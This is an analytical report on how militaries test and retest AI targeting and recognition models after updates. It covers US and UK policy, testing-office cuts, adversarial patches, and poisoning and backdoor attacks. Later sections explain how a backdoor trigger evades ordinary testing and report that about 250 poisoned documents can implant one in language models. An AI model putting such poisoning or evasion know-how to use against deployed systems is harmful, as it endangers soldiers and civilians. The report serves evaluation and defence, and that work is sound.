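Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

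A modified version needs both reviews again if any of these substantially differs from what the officials approved, so that it falls outside the scope of their approval:

- the system's algorithms
- its intended missions
- its intended operating environments
- its intended targets
- the countermeasures expected from an adversary

Suppose officials approve a drone that searches a desert for radar vehicles and attacks them on its own. Adding missile launchers as targets or adapting the drone for use in a city would probably trigger a new review. Retraining the model on more images of the same radars is harder to classify, because it changes every weight but a developer could argue that the algorithm is substantially the same.

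Whether an existing approval covers a retrained version depends largely on how the officials worded it. Approval of one weights file excludes every retrained version, while approval of "a recogniser for radar vehicles in desert terrain" might cover fifty of them. The broader wording works somewhat like a medical change control plan, but without the obligation to list changes and pass marks in advance. Careful officials would therefore state in the approval which tests each retrained version has to pass.

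If the enemy starts using decoys but nobody modifies the drone, the duty to monitor the operating environment still applies, but the separate rule on modified versions does not. Monitoring may lead to more testing without a new senior review.

Four groups of weapons are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms or occupied installations against urgent or mass attacks, and select only equipment as targets
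- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again against equipment only
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers

The air-base gun would probably be exempt from the senior review even after the 300-metre update, provided that an operator can still stop it. It would still need the tests.

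The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause applies to the review requirements but does not mention the separate section on testing, so urgent need alone does not cancel the retest. Section 1061 of the U.S. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* covers notification of these waivers.

Little public evidence shows how officials apply these rules. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense, a military news site, that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review introduced in the 2012 version of the directive. Either no proposed weapon had met the conditions or officials had granted waivers. Either way, the department had no completed reviews to help it judge what counts as a substantial difference.

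### Four datasets and a plan for later tests

The operational-testing manual that DoD issued in December 2024, numbered 5000.101, is more specific about AI. It also reaches further, because it covers AI-enabled systems in general, whether or not they are weapons. It divides the data into four sets:

| Dataset | Purpose | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Setting the model's weights | Developers |
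| Validation | Tuning the model's settings during development | Developers |
| Test | Checking the finished model's abilities and limits | Developers and testers |
| Independent test | Estimating performance in operational use | Testers only |

Testers may also examine the developers' data. The independent test set must not share any examples with the other three sets. It must include familiar cases, new kinds of cases and faulty inputs, and it should grow over time. The operational testers keep it in reserve with the help of a "trusted agent" chosen for each programme.

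A test set becomes less reliable as developers reuse it, and adding new cases helps with this. But the manual does not appear to limit how many results developers may see, and it sets no minimum number of test cases.

Each programme manager must write down the criteria that trigger new operational tests after fielding. The test strategy must list the measures that testers will repeat when the system gains a new sensor or data source, or when the threat changes. Test plans must state how often developers retrain the model and what regression testing follows. Testers must also consider the effects of compressing a model for different equipment.

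This framework would suit the mine-hunting vehicles well. A programme manager might require a retest after every retraining, after a move to a new sea, or when divers find that more than one in five contacts is mislabelled. However, the manual sets no minimum triggers, and the programme manager who writes them is also responsible for delivering the system on time. An independent tester should therefore be able to reject triggers that are too weak.

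Test organisations must also enable "timely detection of data drift", a change over time in the data a model receives. They must support alerts and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode.

The manual leaves out generative AI, reinforcement learning and other "advanced types" of AI, which DoD planned to add once test methods matured. This was reasonable in 2024, when the methods for supervised learning were much better established. But it means the manual's rules on withheld data, retest triggers and drift don't cover the language models in military headquarters.

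### The 2026 push for speed

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 sets the tightest deadline for those models. In the strategy memorandum, the Department of War (2026), the administration's current name for the Department of Defense, directs its chief digital and AI officer to arrange to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. The memorandum makes this a "primary procurement criterion" for future models, but it does not set minimum tests that a model must pass in those 30 days.

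The strategy also creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory requirements. The strategy lists test and evaluation in a sentence about eliminating "blockers". The sentence is badly constructed and could mean either removing obstacles to testing or treating tests as obstacles. The second meaning is more likely because the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding".

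Federal law requires initial operational testing for major weapon programmes, so the board cannot waive it. The duty to retest after a later change seems to rest mainly on Directive 3000.09 and the manual, which are department policy. On a plain reading, the board might be able to waive a retest even though the directive's own waiver clause does not cover retests. If so, the testing requirement has stronger legal protection for a weapon's first version than for the later versions that crews will use for most of its life.

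Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who signed the strategy, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means making a system pursue its designers' intended goals, but this sentence appears in a paragraph about cycle times and adoption rates, so Hegseth may have meant agreement within the department. Under either meaning, he claims that delay is the greater risk, and the strategy includes no measurements of either risk.

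In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, followed by yearly reviews. That deadline passed in early September. In late July, Tan (2026) still argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the directive's definitions needed an update. No replacement appears to be public, so the 2023 text remains the best guide, although the department may have revised it without publishing the result, as NDTV reports it did with its targeting doctrine in April. The White House also told the department to bring its other policies into line, presumably including the manual.

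The memorandum's published text calls for the most advanced models "without delay" but does not repeat the 30-day limit, as some accounts claim it does. It also requires testing, evaluation, validation and verification, and gives the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods. The government must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can materially modify an AI system on which troops depend without federal knowledge and approval. Such a contract clause would prohibit a vendor from changing a language model unannounced, but the buyer would still need tests to detect a breach.

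A third order, a memorandum that Hegseth signed on 28 September, covers weapons and sensors for defending against drones. It requires approvers to treat delay as an operational risk and to use other offices' test results where the cases are comparable. Services also may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to the department's release in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*), so some details may have changed.

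Ending duplicate reviews is sensible if three services are examining the same gun with the same software. Retraining is a harder case because a programme office may decide that a new weights file is not a material change, even though strict configuration control treats it as a new configuration. The office cannot know whether the new version creates a risk until someone has tested it. The safer rule would be to treat every new weights file as material until a regression test shows otherwise.

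### Fewer people to oversee the tests

Much of the retesting rule depends on the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which sets standards for testing later changes to a system and can direct tests of new operating states. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut staff and functions that no law required. He said the cuts would save $300 million a year and remove redundant work.

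The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, examined the effects of the cuts in *Weapon Systems Testing*, published on 30 June 2026. It found that the cuts had left the testing office less able to oversee testing. Staff there told the auditors that they had been assigned more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. A work stoppage on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

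Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that the office had 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, and that the order left 30. The office had 173 programmes on its oversight list in May 2025 and later removed 90. Some had been cancelled or merged, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight.

If no programmes joined the list in the meantime, 83 remained, or 2.8 per civilian post, compared with 1.6 per filled post before the cuts. The comparison is rough because the civilian figures include administrators and exclude military staff, but it suggests that the list shrank by a smaller proportion than the workforce. The gaps in expertise included electronic warfare, which matters for any weapon whose sensors an enemy may try to jam or deceive.

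This is good evidence that the office can check less than before, but weaker evidence that weapons have become worse. The warning about undocumented shortfalls comes from employees who experienced the cuts, and the auditors' published summary does not identify a weapon fielded with such a shortfall, though undocumented shortfalls are hard for auditors to find. The services still have their own operational testers, who may catch many problems.

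A second GAO report, published in October, found a similar shortage in the division that guides responsible use of AI. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. The auditors also surveyed officials on ten AI projects, including some for identifying targets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample from more than 300. Even so, an office without a monitoring plan cannot tell when changed conditions call for a retest.

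The independence of testing may also become a problem. In September, Hegseth ordered preparations for a command dedicated to autonomous warfare. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* identifies a joint task force as the body to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. Putting users and testers together could shorten the cycle, since crews would report faults directly to the people who run the tests. But a commander who had promised a deployment might then also have to decide whether a disappointing test should delay it.

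### British policy and legal review

Britain's main policy for military AI is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, whose directive the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. Unlike the American directive, which covers only weapons, it applies to AI across defence and throughout a system's life. It turns the ministry's ethical principles, including reliability and human responsibility, into duties for the teams that develop and use AI. British programmes also commonly support their safety claims with a safety case, and some of those claims may no longer hold after a model is retrained.

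Britain also has a treaty duty to review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when the department acquires or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

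Article 36 does not define "new". In its 2006 guide to weapon reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross counts an existing weapon as new if a modification changes its function. Replacing an explosive charge or adding a target class could qualify. Retraining may leave the stated function unchanged but still alter the facts the reviewing lawyers relied on.

Suppose lawyers approve an armed drone partly because tests show that its model recognises 96% of ambulances. If an update reduces this to 16%, as in the earlier example of negative flips concentrated in one class, the drone may no longer distinguish civilian or protected objects from military targets well enough for the use they approved. The earlier legal opinion would then no longer describe the weapon accurately, even though its appearance and written purpose have not changed.

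Some specialists in weapons law propose iterative review. Lawyers would join during design, state the conditions and test results on which their opinion depends, and review the system again when an update falls outside them. For example, they could require the system to recognize at least 95% of ambulances in farmland without snow. A retrained version that met this requirement could go ahead under the existing opinion, while a version for snow or a new target class would need another review.

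This is better than one review at purchase and more practical than a complete review every six days. Its weakness is that lawyers must rely on test results they may not be able to judge. If the test set holds only 20 ambulances, a score of 95% means one error, and the sample is too small to estimate the true rate precisely. Legal reviewers therefore need an independent tester to explain the uncertainty, especially when they have to work quickly. The American counter-drone memorandum calls for legal reviews generally within ten days, which is longer than the six-day cycle claimed for the Navy's mine-hunting models.

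### How much delay a test is worth

The best argument for speed is that an old version does harm while the new one is being tested. If an enemy introduces a drone that the model does not recognise, the enemy can exploit that weakness every day until the update arrives. Drones account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, so a defence that misses them can lead to many deaths. The directive allows for this trade-off in principle. It includes enemy countermeasures among the causes of failure, and it states that reducing failures to an acceptable level does not mean never engaging targets.

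Supporters of faster releases can add that much of the old delay came from steps that produced no evidence and did not make a model safer, such as flying hard drives between bases or repeating another service's review of the same configuration. Crews in combat also meet conditions that no test range can reproduce, so an early release may reveal faults that a longer trial would miss.

Advocates of fuller testing make their strongest case when they accept all of these points. An update helps only if it is better than the version it replaces, and nobody can know that without measuring both. Combat is an unreliable test because a crew may never learn what it hit or what the model missed. One release can also put the same error on every drone in a fleet at once. Testing need not be slow if the test data are ready and the tools are automatic, but that takes skilled people. Losing them can delay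 good updates and let bad ones through.

A simple calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Waiting for a test is worthwhile if

p × c × H > t × L

where p is the chance that the update has a serious fault, c is the share of such faults that the test would catch, H is the harm that a faulty version would do before crews withdrew it, t is the length of the test in days, and L is the daily harm from keeping the old version.

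Suppose, as an invented example, that five drones of a new type attack the air base each day. The old model misses 30% of them and the update is expected to miss 10%, so each day of waiting lets one more drone through on average, or ten over a ten-day test. If one update in ten has a serious fault and the test would catch 80% of those faults, the test is worthwhile only if a fault would do more harm than 125 missed drones.

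A one-day test that caught half of the faults would be worthwhile if the harm, H, were at least 20 missed drones. The other nine days of the full test would catch only another 30% of the faults, and would be worthwhile only if H were above 300. For a gun that fires only with an operator's approval, this favours a short automatic test before release, with longer tests continuing afterwards. If the gun can fire by itself near an airport, H may include the loss of a full airliner, which would easily justify the full test. Harm to civilians also doesn't convert neatly into missed drones, so a commander needs separate limits on harm to protected people and objects.

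The calculation depends on the update missing only 10%, a figure that comes from testing. If the true figure is 35%, L is negative, and releasing the update early makes the base less safe from the first day.

Better data could settle much of the argument. The department would need to publish, or at least collect, the share of updates that performed worse than their predecessors, the faults that short and long tests caught, and the time crews took to notice the faults that testing missed. It would also need to separate days spent testing from days spent on transport, paperwork and waiting for a decision. The 30-day target is reasonable for many uses if serious faults are rare and a one-day test catches most of them. If updates often lose the ability to recognize protected classes and crews take months to notice, the target is reckless for any system that can start an attack. The public figures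 from the Navy's mine-hunting project include cycle times but not error rates, so they cannot show whether the target is reasonable. Under Directive 3000.09, the operational test office, which now has 30 civilian posts, is responsible for setting the standards for collecting data after fielding.

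## How deceptive inputs undermine test results

Directive 3000.09 requires tests against opponents who adapt, but an ordinary test set contains only vehicles that nobody has altered to fool the model. Its results hold in the field only if the vehicles there resemble those in the test set, and an enemy hiding a launcher has reason to make it look different. Engineers call altering what a fielded model senses to make it err evasion. Evasion does not change the model's weights, unlike poisoning, which corrupts the data used to train or test a model.

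### Average and worst-case error

An ordinary test score is an average. For m test images,

average error = (1/m) × Σ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ]

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is its correct label and f(xᵢ) is the model's label. The term 1[ ] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, so the formula counts the wrong labels and divides by the number of images. Worst-case error lets an opponent alter each image first:

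worst-case error = (1/m) × Σ max 1[f(x′) ≠ yᵢ], taken over every x′ in B(xᵢ)

B(xᵢ) is the set of altered versions of an image that the opponent could produce, including the original. An image counts toward the worst-case error if any version in the set fools the model. Because the set includes the original, the worst-case error can never be lower than the average error. The worst-case error means little unless testers state what B contains, since an opponent who can hide a tank inside a barn can raise any model's worst-case error to 100%.

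Suppose a model misses 5% of vehicles in a test. The enemy then fits a countermeasure to 30% of its vehicles, and the model misses 60% of those:

(0.70 × 5%) + (0.30 × 60%) = 21.5%

The army expected to miss 50 vehicles in 1,000 and now misses 215, although the model's weights and threshold have not changed. Even if 2% of the vehicles in the test set had been disguised, the test would have shown a miss rate of only 6.1%. The arithmetic is the same as for unfamiliar conditions in the aviation example, except that here an opponent chooses the countermeasure and how many vehicles carry it.

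MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021), a federally funded research centre, recommends in a paper for Pentagon evaluators that performance be reported under both average and worst-case changes. It advises running the worst-case test even where an attack seems unlikely, because it may reveal weaknesses that random noise does not.

### Decoys, camouflage and printed patterns

Decoys mainly cause false alarms, while camouflage causes misses. If a force uses both, the crew has no good detection threshold, because lowering it to detect camouflaged vehicles also flags more decoys. Decoys also complicate scoring. An inflatable tank that fools the model might fool a person too, so testers need a labelling rule for whether "tank" counts as a wrong answer.

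Adversarial patches are printed patterns designed by computer to lower a particular model's score or change its label. A person can usually see them easily, but a crew that looks only where the software has drawn a box can miss them.

*Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) is fairly old but still reports the most useful trial on overhead images. The team first inserted patterns into images on a computer, then filmed three real cars from above, and measured how far the patterns reduced a car detector's score for each car. The table leaves out the design details and calls the two placements A and B.

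| Scene and placement | Random pattern, computer | Designed pattern, computer | Designed pattern, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, A | 22% | 81% | 25% and 57% |
| Street, B | 29% | 71% | 66% to 80% |
| Car park, B | 51% | 88% | 25%, 49% and 79% |

*Average reduction in score. The outdoor ranges cover different cars, light and motion, and the researchers averaged the computer and outdoor results slightly differently.*

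In the computer trial of the street scene, placement A was more effective than B, but outdoors it was clearly worse. A test team that relied on the computer trial would have prepared for the wrong threat. The gap between the computer and outdoor results also varied a lot. B lost almost nothing in the street but fell from 88% to 25% on one car in the car park.

A detector misses a car when the car's score falls below the detection threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector misses a car that scored 0.9 if its score falls by 75%, to about 0.23, but still detects it if the score falls by 25%, to about 0.68.

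The trial is good evidence that a printed pattern can work outdoors, but weak evidence of how often it does. The researchers filmed 5,783 frames with patterns in place, but these came from only three cars, so the frames are far from independent. They also didn't test random patterns outdoors. In computer tests on the car park images, a random pattern cut scores by 51%, so the design may have contributed little to two of the three outdoor results there.

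*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026), a preprint, reports new computer results for the same type of detector. Its average precision, on the 0 to 100 scale described earlier, was 56 on unaltered images. In placement B, random patterns reduced it to 20 and designed patterns reduced it to 6. Woo and Lee attribute the loss mainly to the design of the patterns, but by this measure about 36 of the 50 points lost required no knowledge of the model. Simulated weather, with no patterns, reduced the score to 34. The outdoor figures in the paper come from Du and colleagues, so they are not a second field trial.

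Test teams should include plain coverings as well as designed patterns. If a plain sheet has nearly the same effect as a designed pattern, developers may be able to fix much of the problem by training on more partly covered vehicles.

### Whether a deception survives an update

A deceptive pattern designed against version 12 of a model exploits that version's weights, so retraining may stop it from working on version 13, but a control board shouldn't count on this. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world*, report that their physical deception transferred well between different aerial detectors. Two versions of one model, trained on mostly the same images, probably have more in common than two separate detectors do. Nets and inflatable decoys depend even less on particular weights than these patterns do.

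An update can also make a model easier to fool. In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues use the term "robustness negative flip" for an image on which an attack failed against the old version but succeeds against the new one. They run a fresh attack on each version, because reusing images altered to fool the old version would miss weaknesses that only the new version has.

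One study compared seven published image classifiers, all trained to resist manipulation, on 2,000 small photographs. The attack could change each pixel by at most 3% of its brightness range. Even when the new classifier was more resistant on average than the one it replaced, about 2% to 6% of the images became vulnerable to the attack. In one replacement, the worst-case error fell from 41.55% to 40.65% because 144 images became resistant while 126 became vulnerable.

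The effect was much larger when developers updated a model to improve its accuracy on ordinary images. The researchers tested Yan and colleagues' focal distillation, the remedy for ordinary negative flips described earlier. In the most extreme result, the update cut ordinary error from 15.5% to 5.4%, with negative flips on only 1.1% of images, but raised worst-case error on manipulated images from 44% to 84%. Tests on ordinary images would have shown only a large improvement. Focal distillation used no manipulated images in training, so nothing in the process preserved the model's earlier resistance to them.

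Angioni and colleagues propose robustness-congruent training to prevent this. Developers train on manipulated images and add a penalty that keeps the new model's outputs close to the old one's wherever the old model resisted. Averaged over ten updates, the results were:

| Update method | Ordinary error | Ordinary negative flips | Worst-case error | Images that lost resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
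| Switch to the new model as it is | 12.1% | 2.9% | 39.2% | 4.9% |
| Focal distillation | 7.4% | 1.3% | 54.3% | 16.0% |
| Focal distillation with manipulated images | 9.5% | 1.7% | 43.6% | 7.1% |
| Robustness-congruent training | 10.4% | 1.9% | 39.5% | 4.7% |

The new method is valuable because it gains some accuracy without the collapse in resistance. However, it barely reduces the number of images that lose resistance, and the researchers say it only mitigates the problem. They also chose the ten updates with the largest losses, so an average update would show smaller ones.

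None of these figures predicts a rate for targeting, because the experiment used photographs of everyday objects and animals, and its attack made faint changes across the whole image. A printed pattern makes a large change in a small area. The experiment does show that accuracy and resistance to attack can change in opposite directions, so testers have to measure both for every version.

### Testing each version against deception

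DoD's operational-testing manual requires live fire tests to include evasion, but lets each programme choose the attacks and set the pass marks. A workable test begins with a threat model, a written statement of what the opponent wants, knows and can change. For the reconnaissance drones, the opponent might want to hide personnel carriers or pass them off as ambulances. It can cover, paint and move its vehicles, but it cannot alter the drone's software. The opponent's knowledge is the hardest part to settle. If the opponent has captured a drone carrying version 12, testers should assume it has that version's weights and can make good guesses about version 13.

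The threat model defines B in the worst-case formula. Testers can then run every new version on a retained library of known deceptions, including images from the field and recordings from past trials, because the check takes few resources. They compare the old and new versions case by case and count the deceptions that only the old version resisted, much as they would count ordinary negative flips. Developers will want to train on the library too. Training on part of it is useful, but a version trained on all of it would pass the check without necessarily resisting other deceptions.

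Passing the library check shows only that old tricks don't work on the new version, so an independent team has to design new ones for it. If developers have added a filter that detects printed patterns, the team should know about the filter and try to get round it, as a capable enemy would. The team should put the same effort into attacking the old and new versions, say two days and the same amount of computing for each. If it spends a month on version 12 and an afternoon on version 13, version 13 will look safer than it is.

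Failed attacks cannot bound the worst-case error, however many the team tries, because the rule of three doesn't cover disguises the team never thought of. A successful attack is much stronger evidence because it proves that a weakness exists.

Test results also depend on the strength of the attack. MIT Lincoln Laboratory recommends plotting error against the size of the change, which it calls a robustness curve. Version 13 might make fewer errors than version 12 when netting covers a tenth of a vehicle but many more when it covers a third, and a test at one setting would miss the difference. The laboratory also advises altering the real scene where possible, instead of only the recorded image, and the results of Du and colleagues support this advice.

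Ordinary and worst-case performance need separate pass marks. The update that cut ordinary error to 5.4% but raised worst-case error to 84% would have passed a test that combined the two, with 90% of the weight on ordinary error. The combined score would have improved from 18.3% to 13.2%. If every manipulated image carried the strongest attack found, the new version would make fewer errors than the old one only while fewer than one image in five was manipulated, and the enemy controls that share. A board could instead require ordinary error below 10% and allow worst-case error to rise by no more than two points, with tighter limits for protected classes. This update would have met the first condition and failed the second by a wide margin.

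A six-day cycle leaves no time for a full outdoor trial of each version. Testers could run automated attacks and the library on every update, and hold outdoor trials at set intervals and after any change of sensor, training method or enemy equipment. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists sensitivity to small input changes and rapid configuration changes among the reasons testers struggle to generalise from particular tests. If a version has had only automated testing, its release record should therefore state that limit.

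### What certified defences guarantee

A certified defence provides a proof that no attack of a stated kind can change the model's answer on a given image, so testers don't have to search for a successful one. Formal verification of brightness changes, described earlier, is one example. Another defends against small patterns by voting. The software makes many copies of an image, each showing a different part of it, and the model labels every copy, with each label counting as a vote.

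Suppose there are 100 copies and a pattern of the permitted size can appear in at most 20. If "personnel carrier" wins by 75 votes to 25, the opponent can switch at most 20 votes, so the label still wins by at least 55 to 45. If it wins by only 65 to 35, switching 20 votes would reverse the result, so the label can't be guaranteed. A label is therefore certified only if it leads by more than 40 votes.

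Attacks give a lower bound on a model's worst-case error, and certificates give an upper bound. If an attack fools the model on 30 of 100 images, and the model gives a correct and certified label on 45 others, the worst-case error on the 100 images is between 30% and 55%, because nobody knows whether another attack could fool the model on the remaining 25.

As with the brightness proofs, the guarantee covers only the stated changes, and testers have to check it again after retraining. It does not cover a larger pattern, a net over the whole vehicle or a decoy. Voting over 100 copies takes roughly 100 times as much computing as producing a single label, which may be too slow for a small drone. Certificates are most useful for comparing how well versions resist a narrow threat, and for showing that an update has not weakened that defence.

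### Laboratory attacks and battlefield risk

Many published attacks are a poor guide to what would happen in war. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, says researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratory conditions, with complete control over the data and access to the model's inner workings, so the findings do not necessarily show how well the attacks would work in military operations. Woo and Lee's experiments assume this full access, but a real enemy may never see the model's weights. The patterns on the enemy's vehicles also get muddy, and the drone may film a vehicle from several angles or with a thermal camera as well. An operator may also notice something odd.

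These points justify discounting the laboratory figures, but not ignoring them. Du and colleagues' patterns still worked outdoors, at least on some cars. Random patterns also reduced detection considerably without any access to the model, and an enemy can gain that access by capturing a drone. Armies used nets and decoys long before they used machine learning. The deception does not have to work every time. In the example above, 40% of the disguised vehicles were still detected, yet the overall miss rate more than quadrupled.

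Laboratory tests can also understate the risk, because they cover only the deceptions in the threat model. Field data would settle the matter by showing how much of the measured loss remains with a particular sensor, at realistic distances, and with a trained crew.

DARPA has funded two programmes on deceptive inputs. GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), announced in 2019, aimed to develop defences against broad classes of attack rather than individual attacks. Its researchers released public tools, including Armory, a testbed for running attacks against defences. These tools suit the automated part of an update test because testers can repeat the same attacks on every version, but the scores only measure performance in the laboratory.

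SABER is meant to supply the missing field evidence. According to ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program*, it will build a model red team, a group that attacks systems to find their weaknesses, for autonomous aircraft and ground vehicles that could enter service within one to three years. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, describes a four-month planning stage followed by a nine-month stage with four exercises. These exercises will set baseline measurements for the attacking and defending teams and include repeated tests on uncrewed ground vehicles. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) limits the programme to discriminative AI, such as models that detect and classify objects, so it does not cover headquarters language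 models, which the DoD manual also leaves out.

BAE Systems won a $3.9 million SABER contract (*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026). Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million award in May that includes field tests. No SABER results appear to be public as of early October 2026. If the two stages run from this year's awards, the first set of exercises would end around the first half of 2027.

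Until then, a control board can rely on laboratory attacks more for comparing two versions than for forecasting losses. If the same team, with the same effort, fools version 13 twice as often as version 12, the board has good reason to hold back version 13, even though crews will see different rates in the field.

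## How deceptive data can enter the next update

An enemy can also mislead a model by getting false examples into its training data. Frequent updates give the enemy regular chances to do this, because developers want recordings from the field, where the enemy controls much of what the cameras record.

### From field recording to training image

Suppose the reconnaissance drones carry version 13 of the vehicle-recognition model. They film a road, the model labels the vehicles, and the video goes back to the developers with those labels and any corrections from crews. Contractors choose useful images and label them. To save time, they may keep the model's label wherever its confidence was high. Developers add these images to the old ones and train version 14, often starting from a pretrained model that someone else built using a large general collection of images. The drones then use version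 14 to label vehicles on the next road they film.

| Point in the loop | How false data could enter |
|---|---|
| The scene | The enemy parks decoys or disguised vehicles where drones will film them |
| Recording and transfer | Someone with access to the network replaces files |
| Labelling | A dishonest or careless contractor enters wrong labels |
| Automatic labels | The new version learns the old version's mistakes as correct answers |
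| Open datasets | An outsider adds false images to a public collection |
| Pretrained model | The weights already carry the effect of someone else's bad data |
| Test set | Wrong labels make a bad version look good |

Developers can rarely avoid outside data altogether. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, states that building a military detector without open datasets or pretrained models is extremely slow and sometimes impossible.

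Automatic labels can corrupt the training data even without a break-in. If version 13 labels a covered launcher "truck" with 90% confidence, a rule that accepts confident labels will add the launcher to the training set as a truck. Version 14 may then make the same mistake with more confidence. The case of Simpson's missile recogniser showed that confidence is a poor filter.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), the current edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, describes a close civilian parallel. Some industrial plants use software to detect attacks on their control systems, and operators often retrain it on data from the running plant because normal readings drift. An attacker who imitates the signals of a corrupted sensor during retraining can teach the software to accept them, so it misses a real attack later.

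Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice, because the attacker needs some control over training, but they list several real cases. In one, attackers submitted altered samples of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, which led the service to misclassify that family. In another, attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. The attackers acted after the first release and relied on later updates to include their data. Both services accept material from almost anyone. A military network does not, but a drone's camera still records whatever the enemy puts on the road.

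### Why an ordinary test misses a backdoor

Some poisoning lowers a model's performance on almost everything, which ordinary testing usually reveals. Other attacks affect only a chosen group of cases, such as ambulances, and testing that class against its own limit would reveal the loss.

A backdoor is harder to find. The model behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as a marking on a vehicle, and then gives the answer that the attacker chose. Let q be the share of test images that contain the trigger, e₀ the error rate without it and e₁ the error rate with it:

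measured error = (1 − q) × e₀ + q × e₁

Suppose e₀ is 5% and e₁ is 95%. If no test image contains the trigger, q is zero and the measured error is 5%, the same as for a clean model with the same e₀. Testing on eight million images instead of 8,000 would not change this result. If the enemy then puts the trigger on 30% of its vehicles, the error in the field is 32%.

Comparing versions case by case does not help either, because a backdoor causes no negative flips on images without the trigger. Even if one test image in 1,000 contained the trigger, the measured error would rise only to 5.09%. Testers can raise this share by adding markings and objects that an enemy might use, but this exposes only the triggers they think of.

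### How much poisoned data it takes

The largest measurements come from language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They added documents meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to teach this behavior and 100 were not, although the largest models trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The models still wrote normally without the trigger.

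In fine-tuning, too, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack, whose success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. A rule that limits unverified data to a percentage of the dataset may therefore seem safer than it is. A limit of 0.1% allows about 87 unverified images in a dataset of 86,600, but 10,000 in a dataset of ten million.

These results matter most for the language models in military headquarters, but Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from initial training survive the further training that vendors normally give a model before release. A backdoor that made a model leave one unit out of an intelligence summary might also need more poisoned documents than one that made it produce gibberish. For image detectors, the study gives a reason to count poisoned images instead of quoting their percentage of the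 training data, but it does not show how many a backdoor would take.

The TNO study is closer to targeting and more reassuring. Liezenga and colleagues trained detectors on 1,456 images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They pasted a small pattern into some training images and changed the labels to "military truck". With 20% of the images poisoned, the pattern produced the wrong label at most 10% of the time. With 40% poisoned, the highest rate was 52%, but the detector's F1 score on clean images fell from 94 to below 72, which any competent test would reveal. The detectors also mislabelled many images without the pattern, so the wrong training labels may explain much of the effect.

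This is fairly good evidence that one known method works poorly as a hidden backdoor for a small military detector, but it does not rule out better methods. The original version of the attack succeeded 76% of the time on one public dataset when 30% of the images were poisoned, and stealthier attacks exist for models that only classify images. The TNO team also added its patterns digitally, mostly to pictures taken from the ground. A newer paper, *DETOUR* (2026), describes a backdoor attack on object detectors that it calls practical, so the TNO result may already be dated.

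### Small updates and old backdoors

An enemy is unlikely to control 40% of an army's whole image collection, but could more plausibly control 40% of one update. Version 13, for example, added only 2,600 images to a collection of 84,000. This difference in size matters most when a forward unit retrains on new images alone.

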